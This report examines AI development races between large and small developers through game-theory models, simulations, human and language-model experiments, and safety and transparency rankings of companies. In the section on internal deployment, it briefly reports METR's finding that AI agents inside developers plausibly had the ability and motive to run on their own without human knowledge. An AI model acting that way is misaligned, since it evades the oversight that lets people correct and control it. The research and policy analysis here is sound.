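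The parent company has more to protect if the disaster would also end its other income. Each unit of that income adds 1/3 to the value of pacing but only 1/3.5 to the value of racing. Other income equal to 38% of the developer's profit would be enough to make the shielded firm prefer pacing. But the effect fades as AI profits outgrow the other business, so it could support pacing only for a time.

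The shielded firm would also agree to pace if safety work moved slightly faster. With g at 0.6, pacing is worth 0.439 to it, while racing is still worth 0.435. A modest difference in the speed of safety research could therefore determine whether an agreement holds, even if the firms stayed the same.

The firms' agreement may not be safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that when r + λ is less than α and λ lies between the two cutoffs, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing while the other waits than by pacing. They would be cooperating, but the leading system's capability would still be above the threshold.

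### Models that rivals can't see

In the analysis so far, each firm can always see its rival's capability. In practice, a developer may use a new model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability brings no profit or risk until the firm deploys it, and the rival can't see it before then. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. The rival then races too but never closes the gap.

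For the same equal firms, with β at 1 and a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth 0.400. By their formula, a breach is worth 0.385 if the rival sees it at once, 0.394 with a lag of six months and 0.402 with a lag of a year. The agreement survives only if the lag is shorter than about ten and a half months. With a hazard of 0.9, it could survive a lag of about six years, and with a hazard of 1 or more, any lag. With a hazard below 0.5, it fails even without a lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make the firms want to cooperate.

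Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same lag between developing a model and releasing it. If the lags differed, a developer would be most tempted to cheat when its competitors are slow to release what they build, because it gains during the time a rival that has discovered the breach needs to bring its own faster-developed models to market. A developer's own secrecy delays the discovery of its breach and the profit from it by the same amount, so the model doesn't quite support the conclusion that a developer with more to hide has more reason to cheat.

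Longer secrecy does help a developer that cheats if it can use its model before releasing it. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggested that developers could use such models to speed up their own research. Of the 20 who clearly answered whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected a public release. One participant described how a company might keep its full model to itself and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. A developer with more chips would then have a further advantage, because it could run more copies of the hidden model.

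Large developers may be able to hide more, since a company with a rich parent can postpone the income from a release, and one with its own data centers doesn't have to rent chips from a supplier who might notice. A small company that has to impress investors every year has less choice. But the interviewees named pressures toward openness, including the need to earn money from new capabilities, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Large developers also have more employees who could leak. The interviews did not compare large developers with small ones.

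Outsiders can't easily answer this question. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them but could get it only through oversight.

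Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, which would shorten the lag. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tried something close to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at all four. But the assessment covered a single month, and METR published the results two months after it ended, so a rival relying on such reports could still miss most of a year's secret racing.

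METR also concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without human knowledge. In the model, by contrast, a hidden system poses no danger until the firm deploys it. If internal use is already risky, a secret breach exposes both firms to a possible disaster before the rival knows the race has resumed.

### Slow news and distrust

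At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which examines two reasons for the difficulty. Firms may learn too late that a rival has stopped, or they may doubt that it will ever stop.

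The two firms in this model are identical. Each develops at full speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. The danger disappears once both have stopped. In the main example, with a year as the unit of time, the discount rate is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the hazard is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Measured in years of current profit, each firm gets 10 if they stop together and 1.18 if they race forever. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74.

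Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If it then stops too, the firm that stopped first has lost some ground but escaped the danger. Stopping first is better than racing forever if such news arrives at a rate above

rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here. Racing forever is therefore self-sustaining only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. If both firms were better shielded, with β at 0.05, the limit would be 11 years. In such a dangerous race, slow news alone is unlikely to prevent a stop. It does make each firm want the other to stop first, so both may carry on for a while beyond the point where they would have stopped with perfect information.

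Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm believes that its rival may be a type that never stops. If news takes a year on average, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* imply that both firms are certain to race forever when each sees less than about an 11% chance that the other would ever stop. This threshold is so low only because racing is almost sure to end in disaster. If the hazard were 0.55 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 30%.

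When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news takes more than about 28 months, the firms can agree to stop on a fixed date, although they might also race forever. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because each would rather wait to see whether the other has really stopped, and with quicker news they lose less by waiting. Below about seven months, a firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever is no longer self-sustaining. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where no firm doubts its rival's rationality, faster news never makes pacing harder. If developers deeply distrust one another, an outside evaluator may therefore need to be quick, not just quicker than before.

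Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms are equally trusted, but developers' reputations differ. Suppose Small thinks there is a 50% chance that Large would stop, while Large thinks there is only a 5% chance that Small would. If news of a stop takes a year on average to arrive and the hazard is 1, Large won't stop first, but Small gains by doing so. If Large is willing to stop, it follows when the news arrives. Large, the more trusted firm, therefore slows down last, even though its reputation made it worthwhile for Small to go first.

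## What people, simulated populations and language models do in race games

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models calculate their best response years ahead. Real players may copy whoever is doing well, reciprocate a rival's behavior, or take a risk because they are losing. Researchers have studied this by running one simple race game with simulated populations, people and language models. All players start equal, so the game tests the effects of being ahead or behind more than the effects of size. Experiments in which one player is larger from the start come from research on prices.

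### A race that players learn by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the basic game. Two developers race through W rounds, and in each round each chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Each round yields a benefit b, which they share in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a safety cost c. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed s and pays nothing for safety. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of losing everything, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that probability.

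Han and colleagues mostly set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round. If only one is safe, the other takes 1.5/2.5 of the benefit, or 2.4, and the safe one earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each. In a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, the prize matters far more than this income. The table shows average earnings per round from both.

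| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe, 60% risk of losing everything | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| Always unsafe, 70% risk | 45.7 | 23.1 |

At a risk of 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 67%, it becomes a stag hunt, because a player no longer gains by being unsafe when its rival is safe.

Han and colleagues did not assume that players would work this out. They simulated a population of 100, in which each player follows a fixed strategy and earns what that strategy averages against the others. From time to time, one player compares its earnings, f₁, with those of another player chosen at random, f₂, and copies that player's strategy with probability

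1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

β measures how much earnings matter. When β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more than it does 73% of the time, and someone who earns the same 50% of the time. Players also switch strategy at random now and then. The result is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

In the short race, players earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But safe development tends to spread only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between those figures, unsafe development tends to spread even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. This happens even at risks of 67% to 78%, where a player that trusted its rival to be safe would choose to be safe too. A safe player earns almost nothing against an unsafe one, so few others copy it.

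Retaliation hardly helps in the short race. When Han and colleagues included players who start safe and then copy their rival's last move, the limits stayed the same, because one unsafe round at the start puts the rival permanently ahead. Inspections hardly help either. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds and cancel the income from them, an unsafe developer's average payoff against a safe one, before any disaster, falls only from 152.4 to 151.2. With more than two teams, the dilemma arises over a wider range of risks, since a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

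In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so earnings from the yearly business determine the outcome. By the model's formulas, if inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds in such a race, safe development spreads at any level of risk, even below 33%, where players would earn more if they were all unsafe. These comparisons count only the developers' own earnings, so a risk that is profitable for them could still be far too high for everyone else.

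### Players with many rivals

Every player in that population is interchangeable. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed 1,000 players in networks where the average player has about four links and a few players, the hubs, have many more. Each player runs a separate two-player race against each neighbor, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the earnings. Players copy strategies only from their neighbors.

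In short races with moderate or high risk, the hubs tend to choose safe development and others follow them. The range of risks in which the population makes the collectively worse choice shrinks but doesn't disappear. When the risk is low, the hubs tend to choose unsafe development, and in very long races they do so even where safe development would give everyone a higher payoff.

The payoffs at 60% risk could explain why a hub might favor safety. An unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbors earns 1,220 (20 × 61.0), which makes it worth copying, but once its neighbors have copied it, it earns only 616. A safe hub with 20 safe neighbors keeps earning 1,020. An unsafe hub therefore ends up earning less than a safe one because its neighbors copy it, a loss that a player whom nobody copies does not face.

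Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced the best-connected players, or hubs, to be safe regardless of their payoffs. In the short race, this sharply increased safety among the other players. In the long race, forcing only the largest hub to be safe made the whole population safe in most runs, even where more risk-taking would have produced higher payoffs. When any player could meet any other, forcing 10% of them to be safe had very little effect on the rest. The hub results would be encouraging for a regulator that can watch only a few companies, if AI developers copied one another as these players did.

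A hub, or well-connected player, resembles a large developer only in that it competes on many fronts, as Google does in search, phones, cloud computing and chatbots. It is no faster than its rivals, has no deeper reserves, and faces the same payoffs in each race. Its advantage is that its total earnings are high and its neighbors compare totals. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of links, the network had almost no effect.

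### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had people play an online version of the original game, which Han had helped design. They recruited 471 participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, on top of the income from each round.

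Only a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under these rules, a player gains most by making only a few Unsafe moves. In a nine-round race, a player who makes one Unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that player has only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players are always safe.

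Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's taste for risk, which they measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how people played, and it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference passes a simple statistical test but not the fuller analysis, which allows for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. (The groups were not very alike. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.)

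After finding so little, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rival. Among players who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with a rise of about 0.6 in the log odds of playing Unsafe next, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Part of this may not be a reaction to the rival, because two people who both like taking risks will often appear to follow each other. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the rise is only 0.28 and just misses significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

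The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of lead was associated with a 0.296 decrease in the log odds of playing Unsafe. This association is just significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controls for each player's first move, and not significant when it doesn't (−0.238, p = 0.113). It also depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives four different effects of being one step ahead, and the table shows each for a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

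| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on log odds | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Leaders who had just been careful were therefore more likely to stay careful, while leaders who had just been careless were, if anything, more likely to stay careless. Domingos and Han don't test the last three effects separately, so those effects may be noise. A simpler version of the analysis, with one effect of being ahead for all situations, gives a small positive coefficient instead of a negative one.

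One reason is that both players start level and can gain half a step only by playing Unsafe when the rival plays Safe, so a lead reflects past unsafe play. Winners were unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points on average, but the rules guarantee some gap because the player with more Unsafe moves always wins. People who like to play Unsafe will therefore tend to be in front, which could hide a tendency to play more safely when ahead.

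The payment rule also gives leaders and followers different reasons to be careful. In the last round of a nine-round race in the 60% group, a player who is a full step behind can't catch up and so can't suffer a setback. An Unsafe move earns that player 1.4 units more than a Safe one, without any added risk. For the leader, the same move earns 1.4 units more but adds almost 7 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110 units. (Players didn't know which round would be the last, so their actual choice was less clear-cut.) An AI developer that is behind isn't protected in this way, because a dangerous system can cause a disaster without being the best on the market.

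### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%). GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human participants' 56%. The three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%.

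They also responded to risk differently. The next table gives the share of Unsafe moves for the five models with published figures at each risk level, alongside the human participants and a simulated population whose members strongly tend to copy successful players.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
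| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the simulated population, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People's choices were very different from the simulated population's. Domingos and Han could fit a simulation to their participants only by making imitation almost random, so the theory explains little of what people did.

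The models' play was less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races. Models can also play differently from people even when their averages are similar. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was almost useless for predicting what GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano would do.

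In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved roughly as the falling-behind argument would suggest, choosing Unsafe in 20% of its moves when it led or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which was unsafe in 84% of its moves as leader and 87% in last place. Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were running a company and described its chief's attitude to risk. Across these models, going from the most cautious chief to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, whereas taste for risk had almost no effect among people. With a chief who took big risks, GPT-5-nano was more unsafe in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same sorting effect that complicates the human results, in which a player is in front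 because it has been unsafe.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not test the seven models in the main comparison this way. Most of those are small, low-cost versions, and they may have understood the game better or worse than Qwen did. The choices a Gemini or Claude model makes in a game are not evidence of how Google or Anthropic would behave. The results apply to companies only if developers let such models make decisions for them, and then the wording of the instructions could matter more than the company's place in the race.

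### When one player is larger

Experiments on pricing vary size itself. In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann tested the theory of unequal capacities with 60 participants at Royal Holloway College in England in 2004 and 2005. Each participant ran a firm that could serve only a fixed number of the 300 simulated customers, who would pay up to 100. Total capacity was always 402. The participants could see one another's past prices but could not talk, so any cooperation had to be unspoken. The game lasted at least 30 periods, after which each period had a five in six chance of leading to another.

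| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Predicted price without cooperation | Average price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32 | 65 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 48 | 44 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66 | 78 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83 | 73 |

Equal firms charged well above the price that theory predicts without cooperation, and unequal firms charged slightly below it. With the number of firms held constant, inequality lowered prices by about 12 points. The cartel models predict the direction of this effect but not the details. A five in six chance of continuing corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83, which is above all four thresholds, so every group could in theory have kept the price at 100. The thresholds also imply that three equal firms should cooperate more easily than two, but the pairs charged more.

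The large firm did not undercut its rivals. In the unequal pairs, its median price was 74 and the small firm's was 70. In the unequal trios, the medians were 49 for the largest firm and 50 for each of the others. The large firm also charged the full 100 more often than its small rival did, though much less often than theory predicts for a firm that has given up on cooperation. Fonseca and Normann's design could not have settled whether size makes a firm more likely to undercut, because it gives every firm in a market the same critical discount factor. There was also little agreement to break, since all the firms in a market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row. Inequality seems to have prevented cooperation from forming, rather than led one firm to abandon it.

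Fonseca and Normann describe an experiment by Huck and colleagues in which firms chose how much to produce, and two of them merged halfway through. The merged firm had no cost or capacity advantage, so in theory it should then have behaved like any other. Instead, it produced significantly more than its competitors, which is the aggressive choice in that kind of market. The players may have felt entitled to a bigger share because their firm used to be two. If developers think the same way, a company used to being the largest might resist an agreement that treats it as one among equals, even if its payoffs are the same as the others'.

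Firms can also have unequal costs. *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets* (Mason, Phillips and Nowell, 1992) compared 25 pairs of firms with unequal costs to 40 pairs with equal costs. Over at least 35 periods, the unequal pairs cooperated less and took longer to settle into a pattern. The comparison is between types of pair, so it does not show which firm in a pair cooperated less. Fonseca and Normann point out that firms with unequal costs may have trouble even agreeing on a goal. The firms' joint profit is highest when the high-cost firm shuts down, which it has no reason to do unless the other firm pays it. AI developers with unequal costs might likewise disagree about how much testing is fair, even before either is tempted to skip it.

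### From players to companies

None of these experiments puts a large developer and a small one in a race over safety. Only the pricing games have unequal firms, and they involve no danger. The race games do involve danger, but their firms are equal. The leader in the race game has no more chips, money or customers than the follower, only a history of Unsafe moves. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of how a company that leads because it has more resources would act, and no evidence of whether a rich company that has fallen behind would gamble.

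The stakes were also tiny. A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds after about 20 minutes' work, and had no staff, investors or regulators to answer to. That may be why higher risk changed people's choices so little. A company that could lose its whole business might respond much more strongly, or its committees and lawyers might weaken the response. The tendency to follow a rival seems more likely to carry over to companies, since people also copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which involve no race.

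The most important omission from the human experiment is probably a shared catastrophe. A player's carelessness could never destroy the rival's earnings, so nobody had a reason to slow down in the hope that the other player would follow and make both of them safer. That incentive turns a race into a stag hunt in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A rival's apparent carelessness also gave players no reason to hurry. Domingos and Han acknowledge that keeping risk private is a limitation of their design.

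Researchers could test the effect of size with only a few changes to the game. They could give a randomly chosen player a head start, a faster Safe move or a separate income that continues after a loss, and let either player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Assigning the head start at random would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that usually put a player ahead. Varying the separate income would show whether a player with more to fall back on takes more risks from the same position.

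## Do larger developers score better on safety?

Unlike the players in the race games, real AI developers compete from very unequal positions, and several groups have scored them on safety. These scores can show whether large developers take more care in practice, as the arguments about spreading costs and having assets to lose predict. They don't measure how tempted a company is to break an agreement, because a careful company may be as tempted as a careless one.

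### Nine companies, seven reviewers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies through June 3, 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test a model before release, and protects employees who report problems. Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the grades to numbers (an A is 4 and a C is 2), averaged them within each area, and averaged the six results.

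| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade for current harms, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
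| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | No |

The three companies that scored highest are all large, and Mistral and DeepSeek, which scored lowest, are among the smallest. But xAI scored below Z.ai, a far smaller Chinese developer. xAI belongs to SpaceX and had about half as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Between the two editions, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of the changes may be slight; OpenAI's 2.28, for example, is just short of 2.3, the value of a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel.

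Anthropic offers a rough test of whether growth changes how careful a company is. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, yet it received a C+ in both editions. If revenue had a strong and immediate effect on safety practices, in either direction, Anthropic's grade would probably have changed. But the editions were only about seven months apart, and policies and staffing may take longer to change.

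### A rank correlation for nine companies

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For nine companies the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(9 × 80) = 1 − Σd²/120,

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks.

The next table applies it to AI revenue and to the value of the parent company, or of the developer if it has no parent. This calculation is original to this report, not the institute's, and covers only nine cases. The size ranks are rough estimates for late 2026. Anthropic reported more AI revenue than OpenAI, but Google publishes no separate figure and Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so the revenue order below second place is partly guesswork. The order by value is also uncertain because some of the companies are privately owned.

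| Company | Index rank | AI revenue rank | d² | Value rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | | | 26 | | 34 |

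The correlation is 0.78 (1 − 26/120) with AI revenue and 0.72 (1 − 34/120) with value. With nine cases, a correlation must reach about 0.70 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so both are significant, though the second only barely.

Neither correlation is robust. If Mistral were worth more than Z.ai, swapping their ranks would lower the correlation with value to 0.58. If we assume only that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn the most from AI, in any order, the correlation with revenue could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1, depending on how all the companies are ranked.

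The correlation with value also depends heavily on the difference between giants and startups. Among the six most valuable companies, it is only 0.31. This would fit the argument about assets at stake, in which wealth matters less among companies that could all survive most lawsuits.

Measuring size by compute takes less guesswork, but Epoch AI's estimates cover only five of these companies. By these estimates, OpenAI has the most compute, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The correlation between this ranking and the index is 0.70, and a random ordering of five companies would match the index at least this well about 12% of the time.

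A positive correlation would not show that being larger makes a developer more careful, either. The institute chose companies mainly from a public leaderboard of the most capable models, and added some to represent each region. The three highest scorers are also among the technical leaders. If a technical lead gives a developer time for safety work, as Armstrong and colleagues argued, size and safety scores could be correlated even if money and customers had no effect of their own.

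### What the grades reward

Most of the evidence behind the index comes from what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. For example, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A large company can more easily afford to pay people to write and update long safety documents, so its score may exaggerate how much more careful it is than a smaller one.

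The grades for current harms depend more on how models perform in safety tests, although they also cover privacy, incidents and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C− here and Meta got a D−. Meta still scored higher than both overall because of areas such as governance and its published safety framework. Good governance and a thorough framework may well prevent future harm, but a company that has them can still have a model that behaves unsafely.

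The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. The act of answering can't explain much of this gap. Answering is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so if all the indicators in that area counted equally, it would be worth a sixtieth of the overall score, or less than 0.07 points. The answers might help more by supplying evidence for other indicators, but Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, and their scores differ by 0.01.

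The responses also don't suggest that only large companies have the staff to fill in a questionnaire. Z.ai answered, while Alibaba and xAI, which have far more resources, did not. xAI had answered in every previous edition, so its failure to respond in 2026 looks like a choice.

Some indicators reflect what a company was founded to do. One is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. This favors Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a company might decline to sign and still test its models thoroughly. Anthropic and OpenAI both made safety part of their stated purpose when they were small, so their scores may reflect their origins more than their later growth.

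A developer's country also affects its score. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. None of the three had published a full safety framework. A company that mostly follows binding rules may see less reason to write voluntary ones, and the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this. Nobody can separate the effect of country from that of size, because the sample has only three Chinese companies, one European company and five American ones, and all five American companies are large.

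Several of the lower-scoring companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which makes some protections almost impossible to guarantee. Releasing weights may therefore lower a company's score for reasons that have little to do with how much effort it puts into testing. On the other hand, outsiders can study an open model without asking its developer for access.

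### Promises to the White House

Scoring companies on whether they kept their promises comes closer to measuring defection. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect their weights and report safety results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two coauthors independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with the other coauthors.

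OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Apple signed alone in July 2024, so it had much less time to act before the scoring ended. Both 2023 groups had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its ordinary business fitted the commitments better.

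They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else. This is nearly the same finding as the one for the July 2023 signers, because the forum's six members are those signers without Inflection, a startup that scored 37%.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 signers in the forum | 6 | 74.4% |
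| July 2023 signer outside the forum (Inflection) | 1 | 36.7% |
| September 2023 signers | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 signer (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Membership itself could help, because the forum publishes guidance on following such commitments. Membership also accounted for most of the points that members received on one indicator, which covers sharing information about risks. But a single indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between members and nonmembers is 34 points.

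These results give little support to the idea that wealth makes a company careful. Apple and Nvidia, which were among the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest among the forum's six members, though they were then worth much less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Both were close to the technical frontier, so their high scores and Apple's low one fit the view that a developer's place in the race matters more than its size. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also presented themselves as safety companies from the start, which may be a simpler explanation.

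The commitments also suited some companies better than others. A company that made no audio or images could get all four points for labeling AI-generated content without doing anything. Those points added 13 percentage points to its score, as much as Apple's whole score. Eleven of the sixteen companies got no points for protecting their model weights, but some of them mostly didn't develop models, and Meta released its weights publicly. Wang and colleagues recommended tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

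A company could also score well by keeping promises that require little sacrifice. Every company published its models' capabilities, which helps advertise them. Promises that might delay a profitable product are a harder test, and the Future of Life Institute found that the four highest scorers in its index had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

### Transparency without size

Large companies don't dominate transparency rankings, as we would expect if they scored well on safety only because they could afford more paperwork. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about the data, computing power and labor behind their models, about the models themselves, and about how people use them. According to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index uses 100 indicators, some stricter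 than in earlier editions.

Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* reports that IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Writer and AI21 Labs, two small companies that sell AI to businesses, scored 72 and 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell from 58 to about 40 in a year, but indicators and companies new to the index account for an unknown part of the fall.

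Eight companies appear in both this ranking and the AI Safety Index. The same formula, adjusted for eight cases, gives a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings. DeepSeek's rank differs most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. Since both rankings give credit for disclosure, their agreement doesn't confirm that either measures careful development.

Cooperation with the scorers seems to affect scores here too. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six. The first group averaged 54 points and the second 25. But the companies that submitted reports may have been more open anyway, and Anthropic outscored Google, OpenAI and Meta without submitting one.

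Open developers weren't reliably more transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta, both major open developers, quite opaque. A company can release a model's weights and still disclose very little about its training data.

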